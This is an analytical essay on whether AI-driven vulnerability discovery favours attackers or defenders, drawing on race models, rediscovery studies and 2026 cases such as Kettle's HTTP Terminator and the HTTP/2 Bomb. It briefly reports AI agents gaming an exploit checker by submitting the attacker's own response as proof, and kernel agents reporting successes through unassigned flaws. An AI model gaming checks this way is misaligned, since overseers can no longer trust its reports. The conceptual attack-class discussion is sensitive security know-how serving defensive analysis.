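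Anderson also describes an agency whose staff find a flaw in Windows. If the agency reports it, it protects 250 million Americans. If it keeps quiet, it can spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and its managers get credit for each success. In the race model, an agency that keeps quiet moves its testing hours from d to a. Defenders may therefore be much slower than the number of people working on "security" suggests.

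Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes how the economist Hal Varian sorted defences by whether they depend on everybody's combined effort, the best single effort or the weakest link. Testing for vulnerabilities depends mostly on combined effort, so more defenders make everybody safer. Writing correct code can depend on the most careless programmer, and a good design on one talented architect. The asymmetry argument treats all defence as a weakest-link problem. That fits a company with one forgotten, unpatched server quite well, but it fits the search for new classes of attack much less well, because one researcher who reports a class can help every maker whose product it affects.

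### When both sides search harder

Better AI makes flaws easier for everybody to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson analyzed the effect of a similar change, publishing a program's source code. He started with the observation that after t tests and the resulting repairs, the chance that the next test exposes a security failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Testers find the easy bugs early, so each further gain takes longer, and halving the failure rate means doubling all the testing done so far.

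Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with the source and attackers have to search without it, the attackers succeed λ times less often. But if the defenders also had to test without it, they have done only 1/λ as much effective testing and left correspondingly more bugs for attackers to find, so the two effects cancel. By the same reasoning, AI that makes every bug ten times easier for both sides to find changes nothing in the long run.

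Anderson showed that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, not that the two sides start out equal. In the same paper he repeats that a large number of bugs, each very hard to hit, favours the attacker. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the conditions the result depends on. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent and alike, testers must find them at random, and makers must fix them at once. Anderson wanted readers to look for places where these conditions fail. One of his examples is a new type of attack that an academic has just published. Anyone can quickly read the Linux source code to see whether the attack works there, while building a working version for Windows takes much longer. The long-run balance does not show who will be hurt before it is reached, which is when a new attack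 class does most of its damage.

Equal gains also may not cancel out when neither side has searched much yet. Suppose a program is a grid of 10,000 squares, 100 of which contain flaws, and each side can check 500 squares at random. The attacker finds five flaws on average, and nearly all of them are still open because the defender has checked only 5% of the grid. If both sides can check ten times as many squares, the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender has fixed half of those. That leaves about 25 open, five times as many ways in as before. At twenty times the original number, both sides check every square and no flaws stay open, though the attacker may have used some before the defender fixed them.

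On a grid a hundred times larger, with flaws just as common, the same budgets give the attacker five open flaws, then 50, then 99. The two sides rarely check the same squares, so the attacker gets almost the full benefit of each increase. Bigger budgets for both sides therefore favour the attacker until the defender has covered about half the grid. After that, they favour the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered vulnerabilities. Growth in investment favours offence when both sides invest little and defence when both invest a lot. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, say this happens with software because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has not fixed,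 and a system that does not change has a finite number of flaws.

Murphy and Stone also point out where the model is too simple. Some attacks need several exploits at once, as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did. Systems keep changing, and even repairs can add new flaws. Their main objection is that the model assumes a defender who responds. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. In their account, a shortage of skilled attackers has mostly protected such firms so far, and AI could end that shortage. If the attacker's budget grows tenfold and the defender's stays the same, the attacker gains on a grid of any size.

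Whether more AI on both sides helps defenders depends on how much of the search they have already done. For known kinds of bug in a browser that its maker searches intensively, defenders may be more than halfway through, though Mozilla has not shown this. For attack classes that nobody has named, both sides have probably searched very little, so better AI is more likely to produce new attacks at first than to end them.

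Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total, and calculated how the results would change with more machines. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found within the same time multiplies the number of machines needed by a constant factor, perhaps two. At a factor of two, ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines.

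Their worked example shows how this helps a defender who searches first. Suppose Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month until nothing new turns up. It then fuzzes on 2.5 million machines for another month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most about five critical bugs unknown to Google. Most attackers cannot pay for that. If AI searches behave the same way, a defender who has already spent more than any likely attacker is fairly safe, even with flaws left in the code.

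The example depends on both sides running the same fuzzer. The fuzzer finds bugs in roughly the same order for everybody, with the easy ones early, so the defender has already found most of what the attacker will find. An attacker with a different method would not be repeating the defender's search. Böhme and Falk measured crashes, known vulnerabilities and code coverage, so their results are not direct evidence about new attack classes.

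AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes a similar point about new AI models. AISLE argues that each gain in capability exposes bugs that nobody could find before, and says this is why ten years of continuous automated testing of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, keeps producing results. AISLE is a security vendor and benefits if customers believe the search never ends, but the jump in Firefox's bug fixes in 2026 fits its argument.

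### Do the two sides find the same things?

The formula (d/(a + d))^N assumes that the ten races are independent. If a single factor decided all of them, such as which side gets the better model first, then at even odds the defender would be first on all ten classes half the time, rather than 1 time in 1,024, and would lose all ten the other half. Real races probably fall somewhere in between. The well-known claim that the defender's position is hopeless therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has tested for new attack classes.

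The attacker's chances also depend on how much the two AIs' finds overlap. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes a million likely flaws or techniques, and a weak offensive AI that finds a thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If both draw at random from the same pool and the defender has covered 99.9 percent of it, the attacker's thousand finds all fall within the defender's million only about 37 percent of the time. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, the attacker gets nothing, and needs an AI at least as good as the defender's.

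Defenders are therefore better off when both sides tend to find the same attacks, provided the defender is a little ahead. Two sides running the same model should find similar attacks if they give it the same instructions and similar amounts of computing, but different prompts, tools and targets may still lead them to different ones. Researchers have measured how often separate searchers find the same ordinary vulnerabilities, with widely varying results.

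Anderson gives reasons to doubt that human searchers find bugs independently of one another. Testers have their own habits and skills, so one may test a program until it seems very reliable, only for a second to find a number of bugs quickly. Discoveries also lead to other discoveries. Banks protect cash-card PINs with special cryptographic processors, which date from the 1980s and which few outsiders had examined. After researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000, others soon followed, and Anderson judges that they made the technology largely ineffective. The first attacks helped everyone find the rest faster. A defender who was years ahead in finding the next class of attack on such a device could lose that lead within months of someone else's publication.

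Attackers' rates can also jump for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany could no longer get it legally. Anderson reports that they spent a lot of energy trying to break the encryption. An estimate of the attackers' rate made the year before would not have included these students.

Attackers can also choose where to look. Anderson compares software to the Wild West, where bandits can gather to rob any bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. Suppose defenders have ten times the attacker's total effort but spread it evenly over 100 components, and the attacker concentrates on one. The attacker then searches that component ten times as hard as the defenders, who find a new class of attack there first only 9 percent of the time. This is a serious advantage for an attacker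 who needs that particular component. For an attacker who will accept any way in, Anderson doubts that concentrating helps, unless the attacker is better than the defenders at guessing where the flaws are. If the flaws are scattered at random, no component is a better place to look than any other.

### Layers

The argument for attackers also assumes that one new class of attack is enough to break in, but well-defended systems have several layers. Suppose an attacker has to break k layers, each open to its own n undiscovered classes of attack, and both sides search equally fast. The defender finds all n classes in a layer first with probability 2^(−n), so the attacker breaks that layer with probability 1 − 2^(−n). If the layers are independent, the attacker breaks all of them with probability (1 − 2^(−n))^k.

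With three layers and one class of attack against each, the attacker succeeds one time in eight. The attacker's chance rises to 42 percent with two classes per layer, 91 percent with five, and 99.7 percent with ten. With ten, the defender would need about 710 layers to bring that chance below one half. Adding layers is therefore a good defence only where few undiscovered classes work against each one, or where the defender searches faster than the attacker. If the defender is ten times as fast and each layer has ten classes, the attacker breaks a single layer 61 percent of the time, three layers 23 percent and five layers 9 percent. These results favour making each layer small and simple before adding another.

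The formula overstates the attacker's chances in one respect. It counts a layer as broken if the attacker ever found one of its classes of attack first, but an attack needs all the layers to be open at the same time. While the attacker looks for a way through the last layer, defenders may find and close the way through the first. On the other hand, layers are seldom independent. A browser and its sandbox run on the same processor, so a new class of attack on the processor could get past both.

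### The intruder's side

Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions, argued that the asymmetry reverses once an intruder gets in. A defender has to block every way in, but the intruder must then avoid detection at every step, and the defender needs to notice only one. If an operation takes ten steps and defenders have only a 10 percent chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes it undetected 35 percent of the time.

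In Lohn's examples, an intruder may have to contact the victim's machine without setting off the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send out data without triggering a system that looks for unusual behaviour. Defenders can watch almost anything on their own networks and can slow an intruder down, for example by locking accounts after several wrong passwords or holding large file transfers until a person approves them. This matters especially for new classes of attack. Existing tools may well miss an entry that uses an unknown mechanism, but the attacker may still have to install programs and move data in familiar ways, which the tools do look for.

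Getting caught also puts more than one operation at risk for an attacker. Defenders who study the intrusion may work out the new class of attack, and every other target can then defend against it. Lohn notes that attackers sometimes postpone parts of an operation to avoid revealing a technique. An attacker with a new class therefore has a reason to use it rarely and against valuable targets, which limits the damage but also keeps the class hidden for longer.

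Bejtlich's reversal works only if the attack has several steps. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read private data from a web server's memory, with few defences in between. Similarly, in the HTTP/2 memory attack, the attacker only has to stop the server from working and never enters it, so defenders have no intruder to catch.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Lohn observes that a single failure does them little harm unless it exposes their methods. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times almost certainly will. AI makes attempts easier, so defenders would have to stop a larger share of them to keep the number of break-ins constant. But more attempts give defenders more chances to trace the attacker. After reviewing nine common arguments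 for each side, Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

One success may not be enough for an attacker. A spy who wants to stay inside a network may have to get back in each time defenders throw them out, and an attacker who has to strike during a crisis fails if defenders delay them until it is over. Owners can also limit the damage in advance with measures such as the backups, paper ballots and manual controls that Lohn lists. For an owner who can absorb some losses, the useful figure is the average number of classes that the attacker finds first, N · a/(a + d). Against a defender ten times as fast, that is about one class in ten. The chance that the defender finds every class first, (d/(a + d))^N, is the right figure only for a target that cannot survive a single success. The owner of such a target, for example a system that launches nuclear weapons, can keep it off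 the internet.

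## Whether an AI can find a class that nobody has named

In the race arithmetic, each side finds new attack classes at some rate. If AI could recognise only attacks that people had already described, better AI would not raise that rate, and which side found a new class first would still depend on human experts. The experiments of 2026 suggest that AI can produce new ideas, but it is harder to tell which of them work.

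### Why a search needs an automatic check

A model can generate any number of new ways to attack a web server, but nearly all of them will fail. No team can try thousands of them by hand, so the search needs an automatic check for whether each attempt broke a security rule. In fuzzing, the check is usually whether the program crashed. A fuzzer can detect that a photo viewer has crashed without any understanding of pictures, which is a large part of why fuzzers have found so many memory errors.

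People write many other checks for one kind of attack. A scanner for SQL injection, for instance, enters fragments of database commands into a website's forms and looks for signs that the database ran them. A better AI attached to this scanner would find more SQL injections, but never the HTTP/2 memory attack, because the scanner doesn't measure memory. Even if the AI generated exactly the right requests, the scanner would record them as failures.

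A looser check raises more false alarms. Suppose a search tries 30,000 ideas on each of 30,000 websites, or 900 million tests. A check that gives one false alarm per million tests would give 900, and somebody would have to separate them from the real finds. Kettle, who built a search of about this size, calls the check the most important part of such a system. False alarms hide the good finds, and if the check is too specific, the search returns only what its author expected.

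### Testing the rule instead of the mechanism

The way round this is to test whether something broke a security rule, without specifying how. Kettle's rule was that one visitor's request to a website must not change the response another visitor gets. His system sends an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends a suspicious request over a separate connection and repeats the ordinary one. If the response to the ordinary request changes, the two visitors' traffic has mixed somewhere, whatever the cause. Kettle notes that this can detect kinds of mixing he doesn't know about. The system tries the known forms of attack only afterwards, to see whether the find belongs to one of them.

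The idea of detecting unknown classes of vulnerability is older than the AI systems that now use it. James Kettle's 2016 Black Hat speaker biography already described his recent work in those terms. AI supplies enough ideas to make such a check worth running continuously.

Checking only whether the rule was broken allows a new class of attack to appear, but doesn't favour new classes over known ones. In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The instructions asked for a way for a stranger without an account to run code on the server, and didn't specify a kind of flaw. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the model found one in a little over ten hours for about $25. The attack began with SQL injection, a class known since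 the 1990s. A search that stops at the first success will usually find a familiar kind of flaw, because those are still common and easy to find.

Such a check also works only for rules that somebody has stated and whose violation shows up in what it measures. The HTTP/2 memory attack, for example, broke an unwritten rule. Kettle's test would have missed CRIME, the 2012 attack on compressed headers, because the attacker reads a secret from the size of compressed messages without changing anyone's response.

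### The HTTP Terminator

Kettle directs research at PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites. He presented his system, the HTTP Terminator, at two security conferences in August 2026. He applied it to request smuggling because he had worked on that class of attack for four years and could recognise an old idea presented as a new one.

Many websites have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers identify the end of a request differently, the last part of an attacker's request can become the beginning of the next visitor's. In one damaging version, the website sends responses to the wrong visitors, and the attacker receives pages meant for other people, often with their login credentials.

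Kettle counted a finding as novel if it was a new request that makes the servers disagree, a new pattern or class of disagreement, or a new way to use a disagreement to cause harm. He treated every idea as only a lead until it worked on a live website run by someone else. Without that condition, he says, it is easy to point an AI at a server's source code and collect original requests that no realistic pair of servers would mishandle.

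His system works in four stages, modelled on his own habits: ideation, evaluation, weaponisation and what he calls the cascade. The first instructions for ideation asked for new techniques without naming the attack class, so that the model would not simply recall it. Many of the results still looked as if the model had copied them from Kettle's past papers. The best were also unoriginal, but obscure enough to fool a newcomer, which he considers a hazard for anyone who uses AI in a field they don't know. He also judged that running the same instructions 10,000 times would not give him 10,000 new ideas.

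He solved this by giving the model very short pieces of text. He cut 138 standards documents, the public specifications for web and email traffic, into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to invent one to five requests inspired by each fragment. After removing duplicates, he had 30,000 candidate techniques.

In the evaluation stage, a single rented server tried these candidates around the clock on 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised such testing, sending each site less than one request per second. The program also altered candidates at random and combined them. It found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, about 2 percent of the sites.

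The candidate that worked on the most sites came from one of the fragments, a line about how software should treat a certain kind of response. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that line, since the attack uses requests. The model's own elaborate version of the idea failed on every target, but a plain version worked on more than 200 websites, including an American bank's, and on several unrelated server products.

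Weaponisation means showing that a flaw leads to real harm, in this case that an attacker can receive another visitor's response. Kettle found the models surprisingly poor at this. Even the strongest mistook normal server behaviour for a vulnerability, an error he associates with undertrained beginners. He therefore had the AI write the attack and used ordinary code, which the AI could not edit, to decide whether it had succeeded. At first the AI agents got past this code by submitting evidence that matched the attacker's own response instead of a victim's. He closed these loopholes one by one until the system produced no false positives.

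Kettle also had an agent propose sixteen ways to make this kind of theft more reliable, and had the system test them all on every target. The one that survived removed a timing problem that had forced attackers to send enormous numbers of requests, and it worked very well on a large group of servers. He considers it a new technique that the system invented and proved by itself.

Sometimes the system had the ideas but failed to confirm them. For months, a bug in Kettle's test program corrupted every request of a particular form, so the program threw away working attacks that the AI had invented. He learned of the bug only after two colleagues, following up an odd result, used such a request to break into a company's login server, and he wondered why his system had missed it. Once he fixed the bug, the program confirmed a flood of these attacks, which were the only new pattern of disagreement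 that the project produced.

### How shared-parser confusion came about

In the cascade, each find leads to ideas for the next. Kettle did this by hand at first, studying each result and changing the program. One mangled request made an investment website leak some of its memory, and the system detected this only because the response code happened to change at the same time. Kettle realised that his check could detect only the danger he had built it for. He added a detector for responses that mixed readable text with binary data, and this turned up a server that answered one request with two responses. That may be a new class of disagreement between servers, but he could not turn it into an attack. Further detectors led to a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, which its developers have since patched.

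Kettle then tried to automate this stage too. He gave the AI the evidence for each find and the fragment that had inspired it, and asked it to explain the find and identify any consequences beyond this kind of attack. The AI made small, useful connections but, even with heavy prompting, struggled to make the larger ones that Kettle could see. The system automatically tested the resulting new requests, which led to little. It sent ideas about other kinds of attack to Kettle because it had no test for them.

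Shared-parser confusion was one of these. While examining one of the finds from the line about responses, the AI observed that software which uses the same code to read requests and responses will also apply response rules to requests. In some runs, it went on to conclude that a request could exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle recognised that an attacker could therefore reach a whole body of code that defenders had assumed only trusted servers could reach, and that the idea explained odd behaviour he had seen before. He searched for earlier publications, found the partial overlap with the work on Apache, and concluded that nobody had stated the idea as one that holds across unrelated servers.

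Kettle says that the system proposed the idea and he validated it, and that neither would have found it alone. The one-page summary, PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", while the full paper describes it as a novel attack concept. The stronger label is defensible, but it comes from the company that did the research, and other researchers have had little time to dispute it.

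The automatic check flagged more than 200 vulnerable websites before anybody, human or machine, understood why they were vulnerable. So an AI search can find instances of an unnamed class, provided the check tests a rule that the class breaks. The owners could have repaired those websites without a name for the problem. But the general idea is what lets people look for the same mistake in other places, and no automatic check picked it out. The system still needed an expert to pick the important sentence out of a page of plausible ones.

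### A technique that no model could have read about

When an AI proposes an idea that seems new, it may have read the idea somewhere. Kettle could test for this because he had invented a technique and never published it. The technique uses the back-end server's length limit to tell whether a front-end server alters the text it passes on. He asked the best models available from OpenAI and Anthropic how to detect such alterations, and counted how often they arrived at his method.

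The models never found the technique when he asked a broad question. When he narrowed the question to one kind of alteration and ruled out an obvious but less useful answer, 5 percent of attempts succeeded. He then added a hint, an older trick of his own from which he had derived the technique, and the success rate fell back to zero. The older trick involved both a length limit and a measurement of time, and the models focused on the timing and ignored the limit. Shortly before publication he repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same hint raised the success rate to 30 percent.

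The result is stronger evidence than most about AI and originality because the models could not have remembered the answer. But it concerns only one technique, which is a way of examining servers, not an attack. Kettle wrote the question and chose the hint knowing where they should lead, which someone searching for an unknown class cannot do. He doesn't give the number of attempts, so the percentages could be based on a few dozen.

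Even a low success rate is useful to a searcher with a reliable way to check answers. If attempts are independent, a searcher with a 5 percent success rate needs 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and one with a 30 percent success rate needs 7. A machine that can test each answer can easily get through 45, but a person who has to read and judge that many, probably 43 of them wrong, may well give up or choose a wrong one.

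The failed hint also explains why Kettle fed his system such short fragments of text. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), a commentary by a company that trains security testers, highlights the same observation that more context can make a model less creative by tying it to techniques it knows. This is a problem for defenders who hope to find new classes by giving an AI everything they know about past attacks. The newer models' improvement suggests that the problem is shrinking. It also means that two searchers whose models are one generation apart may differ greatly in how often they have a new idea, even if both are good at finding ordinary bugs.

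### Two old techniques and the HTTP/2 Bomb

The HTTP/2 memory attack, which its discoverers at the security company Calif named the HTTP/2 Bomb, came about differently. According to Luong and colleagues, Codex read the servers' code, recognised that two published techniques would work together, and built the combined attack. Codex was not working through the standards for strange requests.

The designers of HTTP/2 had considered the danger. The standard for compressing headers has a section on attackers who try to exhaust a server's memory, but it limits only the size of the table that stores the headers and presents the problem as solved. The discoverers think its mistake was to address only the ratio of the memory a server uses to the data a sender transmits. On nginx and Microsoft's IIS, that ratio was about 70 to 1, which is harmless if the server frees the memory when the request ends,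 but allows an attack if the sender can keep the request open with very little effort. The ratio was about 4,000 to 1 on Apache and up to 5,700 to 1 on Envoy.

Others had come close, including a researcher who in 2025 reached about 4,000 to 1 against Apache with the header technique. Combining it with the second technique is obvious in hindsight, but 1,000 published techniques would make 499,500 possible pairs, and an expert who examined one pair a day would need more than 1,300 years. An AI that has read about all the techniques can try the pairs that look promising. In this case the check is simple, since a test server either runs out of memory or doesn't.

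The security vendor Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* (2026) concludes that AI does not need to invent new categories of flaw to be dangerous, since connecting old techniques was enough to disable the most widely used web servers. This matters for defenders who are reassured by the rarity of new classes, because existing limits on header size gave them no protection against this attack.

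### How the sceptical findings fit

Mozilla observed that AI had found no bug that an elite human couldn't have found. This is compatible with Kettle's results, because a new class of attack can be easy to understand once somebody has found it. Kettle had seen servers misbehave in ways that shared-parser confusion explains, but he hadn't made the connection. AI can look in many more directions than people do.

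Mozilla's search was also less likely to find a new class. Its model had to reproduce each bug with a working test, and the easiest tests to build are probably for failures that a browser already reports, such as memory errors. Such a search could miss an unfamiliar class without any sign of it in the results.

The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that AI had mostly sped up or scaled existing methods. The HTTP/2 Bomb and Kettle's paper came later, but the finding is still a fair description of most of what has happened since.

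### Cases from the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by WordPress and many other websites, released fixes for flaws that could let attackers take over a site. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) says that people had noted this type of vulnerability decades earlier, considered it too hard to exploit and largely forgotten it. In August, researchers using new models from Google and OpenAI found a way to exploit it. This was not a new class of attack, but defenders had stopped worrying about it, which made it about as dangerous as one that nobody had named.

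Calif announced on 17 November that it had found a serious flaw in Java with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model. Volz and Freedman report in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that Oracle released a patch the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* that a researcher took one hour to find the flaw and two more to produce a working exploit, at a cost of less than $200. The flaw is memory corruption, the most familiar class.

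The nearest thing to a new class came from an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which OpenAI's security team ran in mid-October. The team was looking for flaws that let an ordinary user gain "root" access, meaning full control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the search found 948 such flaws and cost $1.2 million. AI agents first narrowed the kernel to the 7 percent of its code that mattered most for this purpose. They returned 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and other agents reproduced about three quarters of them and tried to build exploits for the most promising.

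Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that researchers then examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques that neither they nor outside specialists in attacking the kernel had seen before. These are new ways of turning a flaw into control of the machine, so on present evidence they are new techniques within a known class. A new class would also have to work against other operating systems, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of these would, because the company kept the details secret for safety.

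The check in this search again tested the outcome, whether an ordinary user had gained root, and not the method, which is probably part of the reason that unfamiliar techniques turned up. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI treated this as an error and added a check that each exploit used the right bug. That was sensible for matching patches to bugs, but the stricter check would discard results like those 20, which were among the most interesting for someone looking for unexpected attacks.

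OpenAI expects that frontier models will probably be able to find all of a software project's vulnerabilities within a few years, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. The forecast is most believable for flaws with a clear test, such as whether an attacker can gain root. None of the autumn's public cases shows an AI recognising a new class on its own.

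### Which side can build the checks more easily

Attackers can use Kettle's method too. The standards documents are public, the testing ran on one rented machine, and Kettle has published the source code and a plan for building similar systems. Unlike an attacker, he had permission from 30,000 websites, but an attacker can run the tests without it.

Attackers also have the simpler check to write. They care about a few outcomes, such as running a command on someone's server or reading a password, which a program can easily test for. They need only one success and don't have to know which rule the designers had in mind. The reward can far exceed the cost. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares that price with the $25 its researcher spent.

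Defenders need a check for every rule that matters to them, including rules that nobody has written down, because their search can't find a class of attack that their checks can't detect. Suppose there are ten undiscovered classes and the defender searches ten times as fast as the attacker. If the defender has checks for all ten, the attacker finds about 0.9 of them first on average. If the defender lacks a check for one and the attacker has it, the average rises to about 1.8, and no increase in the defender's speed can bring it below one.

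On the other hand, defenders can measure things that an outsider can't. A program's maker can plant a fake secret in a test copy and check whether it appears in anything the program sends out. The maker can also record how much memory each request uses and which user's permissions the program applied at every step. An outsider who attacks a closed online service sees only its responses. Like access to the source code, this advantage matters mostly where the code is private.

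AI also makes checks faster to build. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits had used one of OpenAI's models to set up a complete fuzzing laboratory, covering dozens of points where data enters a program, in less than a day. The engineers estimated that this would take at least several weeks by hand. The example comes from the company that sells the model, and a fuzzing laboratory mostly extends an existing kind of check to more code. A check for an unstated rule is harder to build, because somebody first has to decide what the rule is.

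Some of the flaws Kettle found exist only when products are combined in a particular way. One was present in many products from the supplier BeyondTrust, but attackers could exploit it only when the products sat behind a certain kind of front-end server, and he thinks his system was lucky to find such a case. The bank whose access key the system accidentally obtained traced the problem to its own misconfigured equipment. A manufacturer testing its product in isolation would have missed both problems. Website operators are best placed to run these checks, but they rarely search for new attacks.

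AI changes the race much less where nobody can build an automatic check. Kettle advises researchers who prefer to work by hand to choose subjects where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult, so that an AI-driven rival doesn't get there first. In those subjects, attackers and defenders would both still depend on scarce experts. A gap in the defenders' checks therefore does the most harm when attackers can check for what the defenders miss.

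## Whether two equal searchers find the same things

A defender who can check for everything an attacker can may still find different flaws. The argument for defenders depends on the defender finding what the attacker would find, and the argument for attackers depends on the two sides searching independently. Both conditions are about overlap, the share of the flaws found by one searcher that another searcher also finds.

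Suppose an attacker's search of a product will find ten flaws, and the defender has already searched the product and fixed every flaw it found. If the overlap is 90 percent, meaning each of the attacker's ten flaws had a 90 percent chance of being fixed, the attacker has one usable flaw left on average, and none 35 percent of the time. If the overlap is 50 percent, the attacker has five left on average, and none about one time in a thousand. The defender needs an overlap of 93 percent to leave the attacker with no usable flaws half the time. In each case the defender may have found as many flaws as the attacker.

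### Capability and coverage

Two searchers with the same model have the same capability, meaning each could find the same flaws if it looked for the right thing in the right place. Their coverage, the share of those flaws that a search reaches, can still differ.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) shows the gap between capability and coverage. It tests a model on logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules, usually without crashing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code behind 21 known bugs, nine of them in the database engine SQLite. By reviewing the code, the model found 20 of the bugs when it was told which rule the program was supposed to follow, and 11 when it had to work out the rule from the code. So it missed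 at least nine bugs in the second version that it was capable of finding.

The method also mattered, since the model found eight bugs when it had to write an informal argument that the code was correct, without knowing the rule, and none when it worked with a fuzzer. An attacker and a defender who rent the same model may therefore find different flaws because they have set it up differently.

Some of the models had probably read about the bugs. When asked about them without being shown any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that. The strongest model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs, including five of the nine that no model had recognised, so memory probably raised the scores but did not account for most of them.

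The same runs turned up 316 other bugs in these old versions of the programs, 189 of which had already been fixed or were known to the maintainers. Other people had therefore found about three fifths of these bugs, but they had years to do it, while a race with an attacker may last weeks.

Results also vary from one run to the next. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, several models each had eight attempts to find a known flaw in OpenBSD. Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function all eight times but made it the main finding only once. Kettle's models also found his unpublished technique in some attempts but missed it in most.

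Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of finding any given flaw each time it runs. If an attacker and a defender each run it once, the defender will find about 30 percent of the flaws the attacker finds. If each runs it ten times, each will find about 97 percent of the flaws the model can find, so the overlap will also rise to about 97 percent. A low overlap between equal searchers may therefore only mean that neither has searched for long.

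### Estimates from before AI

Before AI, governments had the strongest interest in this question, because an agency that keeps a zero-day for its own operations risks someone else finding it and using it against the agency's own country.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart at the American research organisation RAND, gives the best-known estimate of how often outsiders find the same flaws. It covers a private collection of zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found 0.87 percent of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. On average a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program predicted how long it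 would last.

RAND's researchers could count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret, the flaw still looked undiscovered, so the true overlap among attackers was probably higher. At a constant rate of 5.7 percent a year, outsiders would also have found 56 percent of the flaws after 14 years, instead of 40 percent. This suggests that the flaws still secret after several years were harder to find than the rest.

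The estimate mattered because it supported keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials deciding in good faith whether to disclose the government's zero-days would rarely vote to disclose them.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got higher figures from different data in *Taking Stock*, also published in 2017. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that between 15 and 20 percent are found independently at least twice within a year. Two earlier studies found single-digit percentages. Andy Ozment used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins in 2005, and Matthew Finifter and colleagues used bug-bounty records for Chrome and Firefox in 2013.

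Much of the disagreement between Herr's team and RAND comes from which flaws each counted. Herr's team used flaws that people had reported to software makers, in popular products that many researchers were searching, so its data included many that were easy to find. RAND used flaws that somebody had kept private and thought worth turning into exploits. An attacker's best flaws are probably more like RAND's, and RAND's low figures suggest that defenders will rarely find those flaws by chance.

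### Big Sleep against Fuzzilli

In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite that 150 processor-hours of fuzzing then failed to find. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers still thought that a fuzzer built for a particular target would be at least as effective. Two years later they could compare Big Sleep with such a fuzzer.

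*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Both automatically search code that developers have just added. Fuzzilli usually picks up a change within hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day, reads the new changes and writes a test case for each suspected bug.

From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to 95, but many of these were duplicates or described intended behaviour. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities for which developers had made at least one fix. That left 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli, which he calls roughly a tie.

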